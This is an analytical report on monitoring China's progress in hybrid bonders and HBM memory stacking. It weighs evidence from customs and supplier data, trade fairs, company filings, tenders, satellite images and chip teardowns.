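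To find anomalies, the engineers trained a second model to compress and reconstruct ordinary shipment records, then ran it on all 4.3 million records and examined those it reconstructed badly. This produced 50 leads, including at least four companies that the United States later put on the Entity List. The model also flagged a company that was half an hour's drive from a nuclear research and enrichment site and did not appear online or in company registers. The company had imported lathes, bearings, valves and heat exchangers. The search through shared suppliers had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known buyers.

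Four out of 50 is a far higher hit rate than six out of 3,080. But the number of front companies that both methods missed can't be worked out from these figures. The Entity List is also an imperfect check, because it covers only companies that one government already suspected or chose to punish.

*Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* used data on trade, supply and demand to predict the proliferation risk from nuclear power development. The most useful product code for prediction covered signalling explosives, followed by codes for inorganic bases and a type of pump. All of these goods have ordinary uses, so the model's predictions may reflect which economies resemble past proliferators instead of what proliferators buy. For bonders, a country-level prediction would add little, since China's program is already public.

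The supplier method would transfer best. A monitor could start with Piotech Jianke and Naura, identify the foreign firms that sell them stages and encoders, and look for those firms' unfamiliar Chinese customers. Most would be innocent makers of machine tools, displays or medical equipment, and China has far more such companies than Pakistan does. A company that bought stages, encoders and bond heads from several of the same suppliers would stand out more than one that bought only encoders.

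Governments could run this search on better data than the nonprofits had, because customs services hold every declaration, including those for air freight. The WCO's magazine has published a proposal to search these declarations for controlled goods, using machine learning to find unusual transactions. According to the proposal, fixed tables matching tariff codes to control lists are too inexact to rely on.

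### Tools and parts reaching China in 2025 and 2026

Recent investigations have tracked complete machines more closely than components, but they show that the country listed in trade data can be misleading. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data for 2025. Direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

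TrendForce reports that the three leading American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China over roughly the same period. Some of that revenue comes from servicing machines already there. Companies such as Applied Materials and KLA also manufacture in Singapore, so their machines can reach China without passing through an American port. The $2 billion is therefore far too low as a measure of American technology entering China.

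Silverado puts the United States' share of China's 2025 equipment imports at 9%, or about $4.6 billion, more than twice the Nikkei figure. The difference could come from how each source defines a machine's origin or which codes it includes. The same problem would affect component figures. A German encoder sold through a Hong Kong distributor might count as German in one table and as a Hong Kong re-export in another.

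The United States was China's largest foreign supplier of parts in 2023, ahead of Japan and South Korea, according to David and Stewart. Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can no longer buy American parts, but they can get substitutes for many of these from Europe and Japan, as a speaker quoted by KrASIA points out. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press allies to restrict the most critical components too. Until they do, a fall in American parts exports to China may mean only that a Chinese toolmaker has changed suppliers.

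### Old stock, used parts and domestic replacements

Components can also be imported long before they are built into a machine. Chinese companies had nine months of signals that the American controls of December 2024 were coming, then another month before the rules took effect. CXMT probably bought enough equipment to keep producing HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers. A bonder maker could stockpile components for far less money. If each machine needs four encoders, 44 bonders need 176, which would fit on a few shelves. A monitor might see a small rise in imports and then nothing for two years, while engineers kept building machines from the stock.

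Second-hand parts are even harder to track. A toolmaker can take stages, motors and cameras out of old machines already in China, which creates no import record. If it buys used parts abroad, the tariff codes generally don't separate them from new ones. China's secret lithography program used auctions and intermediaries to get second-hand parts.

The most serious problem is domestic substitution, because it reverses the meaning of the sign. Early in a program, rising imports of parts suggest progress. Once Chinese suppliers can make the parts, imports fall even as the program advances. Suppose a toolmaker builds 20 bonders one year with $10 million of imported parts, and 60 bonders two years later with $6 million. Imports have fallen by 40% although output has tripled, because the imported parts in each machine now cost $100,000 instead of $500,000.

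Something like this may be happening with whole machines, though the evidence is mixed. China's equipment imports from Japan, its largest supplier, fell 2.9% to $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Naura, AMEC and Piotech all had record revenues that year, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs import record volumes of US chipmaking equipment* reports. But China's total equipment imports also reached a record in 2025, so overall, domestic machines were adding to foreign ones at least as much as replacing them. The fall in imports from Japan could also come from delivery dates or a change of supplier.

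To tell whether falling imports reflect a switch to Chinese parts or a failing program, a monitor needs to compare them with the toolmaker's output. If both fall, the program may be in trouble. If imports fall while the toolmaker delivers more machines, Chinese parts are probably replacing imported ones, or the company is using up its stock. Outsiders cannot count a secret toolmaker's output, so they cannot tell why its imports are falling.

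### What the suppliers know

The companies that make the parts know much more than customs does. An encoder maker knows the resolution and serial number of each unit it sells. It often knows the intended machine too, because the customer's engineers ask how to mount the scale or keep it at a stable temperature. It also receives requests for quotations that never lead to orders. These requests can come months before any shipment, and no trade database includes them.

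A supplier should be suspicious if a company with no visible products asks for the same specification as a known bonder maker, turns down help with installation, or wants delivery to a freight forwarder. Each request could have an innocent explanation, such as a start-up that hasn't announced its product yet. Each supplier also sees only its own part of the order. An encoder maker has no way of knowing that the same customer has asked another firm for heated bond heads, so suppliers' reports would be most useful if one inspectorate received all of them.

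The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has tried to obtain this kind of information. *Unfair Trade* (IAEA Bulletin, 2009) describes a committee that considered giving the agency more data on exports, refused licences and procurement enquiries, and more information from suppliers, to help it detect undeclared nuclear work. The committee could not agree on any recommendations. The agency's trade analysts still compare states' declarations with other trade data, checking quantities, dates, and the names and addresses of buyers and sellers. When they find a discrepancy, the agency can question the state.

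Supplier reports could allow a similar check on bonders. Suppose China's declared toolmakers build 100 bonders a year, each with four imported encoders, and use another 10% as spares, so they should need 440 encoders. If foreign suppliers report selling 616 encoders of that grade to bonder makers and their distributors, 176 are unexplained, enough for 44 machines. A surplus of 20, enough for 5 machines, would be smaller than the allowance for spares, so an inspector could conclude little from it.

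The check depends on suppliers knowing where their products end up, which they often don't once a distributor has resold them. A company that reports a good customer may also lose the sale, so few would do it consistently unless the law required it. Once a Chinese factory learns to make a part, that part no longer appears in foreign suppliers' records.

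## Trade fairs and claims that a tool is ready

Customs figures rarely show which machine a part is for, but a toolmaker's staff will often explain the finished machine to anyone who visits their stand at a trade fair. The main fair for chip equipment in China is SEMICON China, held in Shanghai each March. Companies also describe new tools in their annual and half-year reports, for which their directors are legally responsible. A bonder might not appear at a fair or in a report until a customer has tested it.

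### Why toolmakers exhibit

Toolmakers go to fairs mainly to meet customers. SUSS, a German maker of wafer bonders, advertised its stand at the 2026 fair as a place to discuss how its machines fit into existing production lines.

Investors pay attention too. According to 黄 (2026), in *5000亿市值半导体设备龙头发半年报*, Naura was worth about 508 billion yuan in August 2026, after its shares had risen more than 50% since January. A listed company valued this highly has good reason to make a new product look important.

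Exhibitors can also win official favour. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025), an article on the city planning agency's website, praises the first exhibit by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. The city owns SiCarrier through an investment group, so the city was promoting its own company.

### What a visitor can learn

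If an exhibitor gives a model name, a monitor can later search for it in tenders and job advertisements. Wafer size quickly rules out some tools, since memory makers use 300-millimetre wafers. Alignment accuracy and throughput indicate what the machine might do on a production line. A visitor to the fair can also check whether the company has brought a machine or only a brochure, and whether it names any users.

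NHanced (2025), an American packaging company, announced that it has started using a Besi hybrid bonder, which aligns dies to within 200 nanometres. This is a benchmark for accuracy, but a Chinese bonder could be much less accurate and still be useful. 东兴证券 (2026), a Chinese broker, says manufacturers usually turn to hybrid bonding when connections are 10 micrometres apart or less. If the copper pads are 10 micrometres apart and 5 micrometres wide, an error of 200 nanometres leaves 96% of each pad's width in contact, and an error of 1 micrometre still leaves 80%.

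Advertised accuracy also depends on how the company defines it. If placement errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations, but only 68% fall within one. A company could therefore advertise the same machine as accurate to 200 nanometres, using three standard deviations, or to 67 nanometres, using one. A machine may also be unable to reach its best speed and best accuracy at the same time.

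Staff sometimes add details that are not in the brochure. TechNode's *Semicon China 2025 the rise of SiCarrier* (2025) reports that an employee at SiCarrier's stand said customers would wait 6 to 12 months for an etching machine, and compared the machine to a specific Applied Materials model.

### Bonders at SEMICON China

Foreign firms showed hybrid bonding equipment in Shanghai years before Naura did. EVG (2021), an Austrian toolmaker, announced that it would use the March 2021 fair to present a machine that cleans and activates dies before die-to-wafer bonding. The machine does not place the dies, but EVG listed high-bandwidth memory among its uses.

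SEMICON China 2026 ran from March 25 to 27. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026), citing the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, lists the Qomola HPD30, a hybrid bonder for 300-millimetre wafers, among Naura's exhibits. According to the newspaper, Naura was among the first Chinese companies to complete process verification of die-to-wafer hybrid bonding at a customer. TrendForce does not name the customer or give the tool's alignment accuracy or throughput. Piotech also attended, and South Korea's Hanmi brought a TC bonder for packages that place chips side by side.

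The organiser's membership list can reveal smaller companies. Shanghai Guangjian (上海光键) joined the industry association SEMI on February 26, 2026, four weeks before the fair and just over three years after its founding. Its entry in SEMI's member directory lists hybrid bonders for die-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer work. The company wrote that description itself and mentioned no sales.

### SiCarrier's debut

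SiCarrier first exhibited in March 2025, at a stand so crowded that TechNode's writer struggled to get near the front. The company is a useful case for judging how long a state-backed toolmaker can work before showing anything, although reports of its debut don't mention a bonder.

Sources disagree about SiCarrier's age because there are two companies. *China's Semiconductor Rising Star SiCarrier Unveils Chipmaking Devices to Break Foreign Monopoly* (zhangxinyue, 2025) dates the parent, SiCarrier Technology, to 2021 and SiCarrier Industrial to 2022. The parent was therefore between three and a quarter and four and a quarter years old at the debut. The work may have started earlier, since the president of SiCarrier's inspection-tool business was a Huawei veteran, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions*.

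SiCarrier presented five new machines at a trade fair, for etching and for growing or depositing films. Its catalogue covered almost every type of wafer-processing tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full spectrum of chipmaking equipment*. Eight weeks later, TechInsights reported that some of its measurement and inspection tools had already succeeded commercially at leading Chinese chip factories. Customers could hardly have tested and bought them in that time, so at least some tools must have been in factories before the fair. An analyst who relied on the fair would have discovered them at about the time customers were placing repeat orders.

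SiCarrier's debut at the fair revealed its range of products more than the existence of the program, because other evidence was already available. TrendForce reports that a SiCarrier patent on making advanced chips with older lithography machines drew press coverage in 2023, and that Bloomberg had linked the company to Huawei before the fair. The United States put SiCarrier on its Entity List in December 2024.

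Reports of trade fairs can also misstate what a company exhibited. TrendForce's 2026 article describes SiCarrier as the previous year's standout in lithography, with a series of lithography tools named after mountains. TechNode's writer attended the fair and saw no lithography machines, and in the Shenzhen article the mountain names belong to etching and deposition tools. A monitor who had read only TrendForce's article would have credited SiCarrier with a machine much harder to build than any it exhibited.

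### Launched, delivered, validated, in volume production

Companies and journalists use a small set of phrases for a tool's progress, and investors often treat them as interchangeable. They correspond to different stages:

| Wording | What has happened | Stage | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched (发布) | The company has announced the tool | 3 | A customer |
| Delivered (交付) | A machine has gone to a customer, perhaps on trial | 4 | Acceptance and full payment |
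| Validated (通过验证) | The machine has passed the customer's tests | End of 4 | Another order |
| Batch orders (批量订单) | A customer has ordered several machines | Near 5 | Delivery, or long experience with the first machine |
| In volume production (量产) | The toolmaker builds many, or the customer makes chips with them in quantity | 5 or 6 | A clear statement of which is true |

"Mass production" is the hardest claim to interpret. ACM Research's Shanghai company said at the 2026 fair that all its newly exhibited products had entered mass production. This could mean that the company was building the machines in series, or that customers were using them on busy production lines. Only the second meaning would be evidence about a customer's output.

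AMEC was more specific about its tungsten deposition tool. According to TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026), the tool had completed "volume production validation" at leading Chinese memory makers and had begun to receive batch orders. That puts the tool near the fifth stage, though AMEC did not name the customers.

### Naura's two hybrid bonders

Within 14 months, Naura went from saying nothing about its bonders to reporting volume orders for them. In August 2025, 北方华创's *2025年半年度报告* (2025) mentioned hybrid bonding as one technique in the field. The only bonding products it named were temporary bonders and debonders from Kingsemi, a company Naura had just taken over. A temporary bonder fixes a thin wafer to a carrier while other machines process it, so it cannot build a stack.

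Seven months later Naura exhibited a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder that had reportedly already passed a customer's process tests. Unless those tests took less than seven months, the customer already had the machine when Naura published its report, which did not mention it. A monitor who checked company reports every six months would have missed most of the fourth stage.

Naura disclosed more in its next half-year report, in August 2026. The company said it had launched both a wafer-to-wafer and a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder for 300-millimetre wafers, and that the die-to-wafer machine had entered customer use, according to Park (박유민, 2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews. "Customer use" falls somewhere between passing tests and running in volume. Naura also publishes a short official summary, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (北方华创, 2026), which does not mention the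 bonders because it covers only finances and shareholders.

Brokers soon made stronger claims. On September 1, 中财网's *北方华创键合设备批量出货 国产替代加速放量* (2026) summarised research notes stating that Naura had shipped bonding equipment in batches, which could include Kingsemi's temporary bonders. By October 14, a second summary, 中财网's *北方华创平台优势凸显 受益国产扩产与工艺升级* (2026), described hybrid bonders specifically as being in batch supply. Two days later, Yicai Global cited filings that reported volume orders. These orders partly support the brokers, but the machines may arrive months after they are ordered.

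Naura's accounts do not show whether its bonders are ready. It had revenue of 20.16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At the price reported for SK hynix's TC bonders, selling 44 bonders would have brought in about 4% of that, and selling five would have brought in less than 0.5%. 黄 reports that Naura's gross margin fell from 42.17% to 40.07%, partly because it spent more on upgrading parts while customers were validating new products. Some of its new tools evidently still needed changes, but Naura did not say which.

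### AMEC, Maxwell and U-Precision

AMEC's most ambitious packaging claim is a target to cover at least 70% of the equipment types needed for advanced packaging within five years, through its own research and acquisitions, according to Park. Its existing packaging business centres on etching the holes for through-silicon vias. Its plasma dicing machine reached validation with major Chinese customers in 2026, and in the first half of that year it began developing a machine for the metal layer under chip bumps.

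China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that AMEC has developed 54 types of high-end equipment since 2004 and has a company-wide target of more than 100 within five years, which would be over 60% of all types. To meet it, AMEC would have to add more than nine types a year, compared with an average of about two and a half so far. Acquisitions make this less far-fetched, but they also mean that another company may have finished a machine years before it appears in AMEC's catalogue.

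Coverage of 70% is an awkward measure for anyone monitoring the program, because AMEC could reach it without selling a bonder, the tool a memory line needs to stack chips.

Maxwell has reportedly "developed" its hybrid bonder, which implies that it has at least a prototype. U-Precision "offers" its HBM equipment, so the product is presumably for sale, but it may not have a buyer. Neither word shows that a memory maker has tested the equipment, so both companies rank well below Naura until firmer evidence appears.

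| Product or plan | Claim | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Naura die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | In customer use by August 2026, volume orders by October | 4, close to 5 |
| Naura wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Launched by August 2026 | 3 |
| AMEC plasma dicing machine | In customer validation in 2026 | 4 |
| AMEC coverage of 70% of packaging tool types | Target for about 2031 | None yet |
| Maxwell hybrid bonder | Developed | 2 |
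| U-Precision HBM packaging equipment | On offer | 3 |
| Shanghai Guangjian hybrid bonders | Listed among its products | 3 |

### Checking old claims against sales

魏 (2026) explains in *净利润同比增长74%创新高，半导体设备龙头业绩分化* that toolmakers generally book revenue only once a customer accepts the tool. If a company sells little besides bonders, its revenue is therefore a good check on its earlier claims that its tools are ready.

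Piotech Jianke is close to such a company. Its first bonder was in validation in April 2023, and its 2024 revenue was about five times SK hynix's reported price for a bonder, so that claim held up. But its revenue in the first half of 2025 was less than a tenth of that price. Anyone who had assumed steady growth after validation would have greatly overestimated its deliveries.

Customers' advance payments appear in the accounts before revenue does, but Piotech reports them only for the whole group. They totaled 5.13 billion yuan in June 2026, more than fifty times the bonder subsidiary's 2024 revenue. Most were presumably for deposition machines.

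Other promises have slipped. In March 2026 Hanmi planned to introduce its next memory-stacking machine, the Wide TC Bonder, in the second half of the year. By October, Chiang reported, the launch had moved to 2027. Hanmi already sells TC bonders for HBM4, so a similar delay at a Chinese newcomer would not be a sign of failure. The lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had promised a machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023. TechNode reported that SMEE's stand at the 2025 fair was almost empty, with brochures about temperature control and interferometers, and only a mention of a 90-nanometre machine in a dark back corner.

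SiCarrier's claims have fared better, though the evidence is thinner. TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Maker SiCarrier Reportedly Hits RMB65B Valuation, Secures Billion-Yuan Orders* (2025) cites unnamed sources who say that by September 2025 the company had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan from customers including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Li's *China's SiCarrier returns to equipment expo with bold claims* reports that at a fair in Wuxi that same week, the company showed only images and scale models of its process tools, and that people in the industry had doubts. SiCarrier may have brought models because the machines were not ready, but it could equally have done so because all the machines were going to customers or because it did not want competitors looking inside them.

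### Exaggeration, silence and absence

Chinese toolmakers have reasons to exaggerate their progress and to keep quiet about their customers. Investors reward progress, which encourages companies and brokers to describe it in the strongest terms available. Naming a customer could expose the customer to American sanctions and the toolmaker to the loss of foreign parts. NHanced could safely announce that it had a Besi bonder in Morrisville, North Carolina, but Naura has not publicly linked its bonder to a factory. Public claims are therefore likely to overstate how well a tool works and omit where it is.

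Toolmakers also normally stay silent before a launch. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) infer in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!* that the Dutch lithography firm ASML is developing a die-to-wafer bonder, based on patents, a news report and the company's own plans, although ASML has announced nothing. If a listed European company can develop a tool without exhibiting it, a Chinese program's absence from a trade fair is poor evidence that the program does not exist.

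A company's absence from a fair where it used to exhibit is, on its own, fairly weak evidence that it has moved its work out of sight. Suppose that in any year 15% of toolmakers skip a fair for ordinary reasons, such as cost or having nothing new to show, and that 90% of those hiding their work skip it. If we first put the chance that a company is hiding its work at 2%, its absence would raise that to about 11%. SiCarrier was missing from SEMICON China in 2026, but two of its subsidiaries attended, which would be unlikely if the company were trying to avoid attention.

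It could be more telling if one product disappears from an otherwise busy stand. SMEE kept exhibiting without its promised lithography machine, and visitors could not tell whether the project had failed or become secret. To find out, a monitor would have to check whether the engineers, suppliers and money had gone too. Naura agreed in October 2026 to buy a second bonder developer. If hybrid bonders disappeared from its stand and its reports the following year while it kept both development teams, failure would be an unlikely explanation.

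## Tenders, tool deliveries and finished memory

A chipmaker that buys a bonder also has to order the rest of the production line, install it in a building and get the finished memory into a processor. Any of these steps can leave a public record, even if the toolmaker stops exhibiting the bonder at trade shows. These records appear later than most patents and job advertisements, but they are better evidence of how much memory a country can stack.

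### XMC's tender

A tender is an invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract. XMC, a Wuhan contract chipmaker that YMTC controls, issued one for a project to develop HBM packaging technology and build a production line. XMC planned to add 16 sets of equipment and produce more than 3,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *XMC Initiates IPO Plan, Potentially Becoming China’s First HBM Foundry* (2024).

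XMC's announcement almost certainly dates from March 2024, although TrendForce's *Huawei and XMC Collaborate to Develop HBM* (2024) puts it in March 2023. Chan, in *Chinese foundry to set up production line for HBM memory*, reported the invitation to bid in early March 2024, and TrendForce still called the project recent that May. The article with the earlier date also assigns a May 2024 Reuters report to May 2023, so it probably dates both events a year too early. A monitor who relied on it would think XMC had had an extra year to get the line working.

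In March 2024 XMC also announced its first outside funding round, which increased its registered capital by about 2.7 billion yuan, and by May it was preparing a stock market listing. TrendForce's *Progress Made in Chinese Consortium's Development of HBM* (2024) reports that Reuters found the plant in company registration documents, and that the plant was to start operating in February 2024. Since the tender for its equipment came a month later, construction more likely started in February.

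The most useful detail in the tender was that XMC proposed to stack whole wafers instead of placing dies one at a time. It had announced a wafer-stacking technique in December 2018 and had since managed to stack three wafers. A monitor could therefore have worked out in 2024 that XMC would need wafer-to-wafer bonders, and very few of them. Three thousand wafers a month is about four an hour. If a bonder joined six pairs of wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, one machine could handle that volume.

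The line's output could still be large. Assuming 500 memory dies per wafer, XMC would process 18 million dies a year. The slow 44-bonder line that supplies 100,000 AI chips would use 19.2 million, so the line XMC requested is roughly large enough to matter under an agreement. It is unclear from reports of the tender whether the 3,000 wafers are single wafers or finished stacks of several wafers each. If they are stacks, the line would be several times larger.

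Neither TrendForce nor Chan names a winning bidder, and no award notice seems to have reached the press. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that XMC had bought its equipment, but the report did not name the suppliers. A monitor would therefore know the buyer, the method and the line's planned output, but not whether the bonders came from a Chinese company or an Austrian one, and only the Austrian company would report the sale.

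### Counting awards on tender portals

Chinese chipmakers that spend public money often post their tenders on procurement portals, and later post the names of the winners. Analysts copy these awards into a spreadsheet, recording the buyer, the type of machine, the quantity and the winner's nationality. They can then calculate how much of each type Chinese firms supply:

*domestic share = machines awarded to Chinese suppliers ÷ all machines awarded*

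Consultancies sell tables of this data. For example, *中国半导体前沿月报* (亚化咨询, 2023) advertises monthly spreadsheets of equipment imports, packaging projects and equipment awards at Chinese wafer factories. The firm does not guarantee that its information is complete. Its award table covers wafer factories, and its import table covers machines used before packaging, so a foreign bonder that a packaging contractor bought could be missing from both.

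The tender portals omit purchases that a company negotiates directly with a supplier. They also omit machines on loan, which is a serious gap because a toolmaker often lends its first machine to a customer for testing. The customer has nothing to announce until it decides to buy, so it could test a bonder for a year without the machine appearing on a portal.

Missing purchases can badly distort estimates of the domestic share. Suppose a portal lists 100 machines, 60 of them Chinese, and the same factories bought another 100 directly. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if all the unlisted machines were foreign, to 80%, if all were Chinese.

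A domestic share calculated across all machines can also hide dependence on foreign bonders, the machines that matter here. If XMC had bought 12 of its 16 tools from Chinese suppliers, its domestic share would have been 75%, even if every bonder had come from abroad. Analysts monitoring the program need the share for bonders alone, but so few bonders go to tender that one order could move that share from zero to half.

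### What Chinese toolmakers have delivered

Hwatsing has the clearest delivery to a Chinese HBM line. Park reports that Hwatsing has supplied some of its advanced polishing machines to the HBM line of an unnamed major Chinese memory maker. In the first half of 2026, the company also shipped the first of its new thinning machines for advanced memory. These deliveries are good evidence that someone in China is equipping a line to stack memory, but not that the line will use hybrid bonding. Manufacturers that join dies with bumps also polish the back of the thinned wafer to expose the copper vias.

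An HBM order for a Chinese toolmaker may not be for a Chinese production line. TrendForce's *China’s ACM Reportedly Lands Memory Giant Orders* (2025) reports that Samsung has bought ACM Research's machines for filling vias with copper, and that SK hynix and Micron use its wafer-cleaning machines on their HBM lines. In the third quarter of 2025, ACM won an order worth more than 200 million yuan for HBM packaging equipment, with delivery due in the first half of 2026. The article describes the customer only as a leading global memory manufacturer, so it could easily be one of those three.

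Brokers' notes are weaker evidence than delivery reports. In May 2026 东吴证券 wrote that CXMT had begun to expand HBM production and would spend part of the 29.5 billion yuan from its share sale on upgrading HBM. Wang and colleagues studied the prospectus and found no mention of HBM, though CXMT may well be expanding production anyway. The broker also recommends eight makers of packaging equipment, including three with bonding products (Piotech, Kingsemi and Maxwell). It lists Naura only for etching, although Naura had exhibited a hybrid bonder two months earlier.

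The table gives the strongest public evidence for each kind of machine.

| Step | Chinese supplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | AMEC, Naura | AMEC's main packaging product |
| Filling them with copper | ACM | In use at Samsung |
| Filling them with copper | Naura | Launched in 2026 |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Delivered to a Chinese HBM line |
| Thinning | Hwatsing | First new machine for advanced memory shipped in early 2026 |
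| Plasma dicing | AMEC | In customer validation |
| Bonding | Naura | Volume orders from unnamed customers |
| Bonding | Piotech | Delivered to unnamed makers of advanced memory |

### No known Chinese bonder in HBM production

No public source establishes that a Chinese bonder is stacking HBM in production. Naura's volume orders are the closest evidence, but its customers could be using the machine for processors or image sensors. Piotech's memory customers might include YMTC, which has used hybrid bonding for its flash memory for years.

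CXMT probably doesn't need a hybrid bonder yet. Wang and colleagues write that outsiders still debate whether it uses mass reflow or the film method, both of which join dies through bumps. No report names a Chinese supplier for CXMT's bonders. In 2024, according to TrendForce's summary of the Reuters report, CXMT and other Chinese chip companies were regularly meeting South Korean and Japanese toolmakers to buy equipment for HBM development. CXMT developed its first HBM samples with Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company. Most likely, CXMT or Tongfu stacks the memory on foreign bonders. XMC, which planned to stack whole wafers with hybrid bonding, is a better candidate for a domestic machine.

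If that is right, most of the bonders used to make Chinese HBM in late 2026 could still come from foreign suppliers, and collecting those suppliers' sales records under an agreement would give a fairly complete initial list. The list would become less complete with every Chinese-made bonder that entered production. Because Chinese toolmakers rarely name customers, a monitor relying on public reports might not notice the change for a year or more.

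### The Shanghai packaging plant

Buildings are harder to hide than bonding machines, and one Chinese HBM plant became public two years before it was due to open. In June 2024 CXMT's parent company, Innotron, signed a contract through a Shanghai subsidiary to secure land for an advanced packaging plant expected to cost 17.1 billion yuan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Clarke's *CXMT to invest US$2.35 billion in AI memory packaging fab*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors* adds that the plant would start production by mid-2026 and have a capacity of 30,000 units a month.

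The report does not define a unit. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant would make 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 45,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. The investment would then be about $6,700 per stack of annual output, which is implausibly high. If a unit is a wafer with 500 memory dies, the plant could make enough twelve-die stacks for about 940,000 such chips a year, even after losing half the dies. Wafers are the more likely unit, but some of the capacity may not be for HBM. Tom's Hardware expected a plant this expensive to offer other kinds of packaging too.

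The packaging plant's opening date has passed, but no company statement or news report seems to confirm that it is running. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's Shanghai site to begin increasing its output of DRAM wafers in 2027, but their forecast doesn't cover packaging. The packaging plant could be late, or it could be operating without an announcement. Either way, a monitor who had recorded the land contract in 2024 would now have good reason to ask for a visit.

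CXMT also has other places to stack memory. Wang and colleagues report that two packaging and testing companies operate next to CXMT's main factory in Hefei, and that one gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Installing a few bonders in a building like theirs would require no land contract and might never make the news.

### What satellite images and permits can show

Satellite images can date a plant's construction fairly well. A monitor comparing images taken months apart can see when builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed cooling equipment on it. Full car parks and regular truck traffic would suggest that people had started working there, but none of these signs shows what the plant makes.

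A packaging plant is also harder to recognise than a wafer factory, which usually needs a large electricity substation, gas tanks and extensive water treatment. Stacking memory takes clean rooms and some of the same chemicals, but if the wafer factory has already etched and filled the vias, the packaging building can look much like any other electronics plant. The bonders could occupy a single room in a building otherwise used for ordinary packaging. There seems to be no published satellite study of the Shanghai site, although a government with its own satellites may well have made one.

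Permits can provide some of the information missing from images. In China, a developer usually has to publish an environmental assessment before building a factory, and these assessments often list the planned output, main machines and chemicals. A list with copper plating, wafer thinning and bonding machines would be far more informative than an image of the roof. But the company may remove trade secrets from the published version, and it may later change what it plans to install. For the Shanghai plant, the land contract is the closest thing to a permit that is widely known.

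Images and permits are most useful together. If an assessment describes a small packaging workshop but images show a building five times too large, with its own substation, a monitor can ask the owner about the discrepancy. Equipment that replaces older machines inside an existing plant would not appear in images and might need only a minor permit.

### How a teardown identifies a stack

Once outsiders can obtain a processor containing the memory, a laboratory can X-ray the package to count the layers, then cut through the stack, polish the cut surface and examine it under an electron microscope. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* covers connection spacing, via density, bonding materials, the material that fills the gaps between dies, and the method of cutting the dies apart.

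These features show how the manufacturer joined the dies. Solder between two copper contacts means bumps, while copper fused directly to copper means hybrid bonding. If there are bumps, the material filling the gap between the dies helps distinguish the two main methods, since the film method leaves a film there and mass reflow leaves moulding material.

The laboratory identifies the maker by comparing the die's memory cells, circuit layout and any markings with those of known products, because the brand on the outside may not identify the maker. For example, TechInsights' *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis* examines a memory part with a Powev product number that contains a CXMT die. The laboratory can use such a study as a reference for recognising CXMT's memory in an HBM stack, although HBM dies have a different layout.

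However, the company that stacked the dies may not have made them. XMC gets its memory dies elsewhere, and Tongfu has worked on stacks with CXMT dies. A teardown is also poor evidence of who built the bonder, because two machines using the same method can leave very similar joints. A monitor could learn from a stack that China has mastered hybrid bonding without learning whether Naura or Besi built the bonder.

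### What is inside Huawei's processors

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained Huawei's Ascend 910C processor and completed its first analyses, which it released to early-access subscribers. The results became widely public on October 3. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that several samples contained processor dies from TSMC and older memory from Samsung and SK hynix. The memory was HBM2E, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*.

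China may still have been able to stack memory in 2025. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month before the American restrictions took effect. With so much foreign memory in storage, Huawei would have used it whether or not a small Chinese line was running.

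A laboratory that opened only a few processors could also miss such a line by chance. If 5% of Huawei's processors contained Chinese stacks, one that opened five at random would have a 77% chance of finding none. If 20% did, the chance would still be 33%.

Teardowns should become more informative as the stockpile runs out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, models Huawei's stock as used up in 2026. Smuggling makes the results harder to interpret. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) says Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and relays reports of smuggling through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries who ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and mount it on Chinese processors. Two processors of the same model could therefore contain memory from different countries, so a laboratory would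 need samples from several buyers.

Huawei's newer processors, the Ascend 950 series, use memory that Huawei has given its own names. TrendForce reported in September 2026 that the company had not disclosed where or how the memory was made. Epoch AI examined a purported photograph of the 950PR, in which the memory modules seem to sit too far from the processor dies to be HBM. This suggests a slower type that CXMT already made in large amounts. The reasoning is sensible, and the stated bandwidth supports it, but a photograph of uncertain origin is much weaker evidence than a cross-section of the package.

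The more powerful 950DT, due in late 2026, is the more useful processor to take apart. Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and XMC together would supply HBM for about 240,000 of these processors in 2026, and smuggled HBM would be enough for another 80,000. Opening a handful from different buyers could test whether Chinese companies are the main source of the memory.

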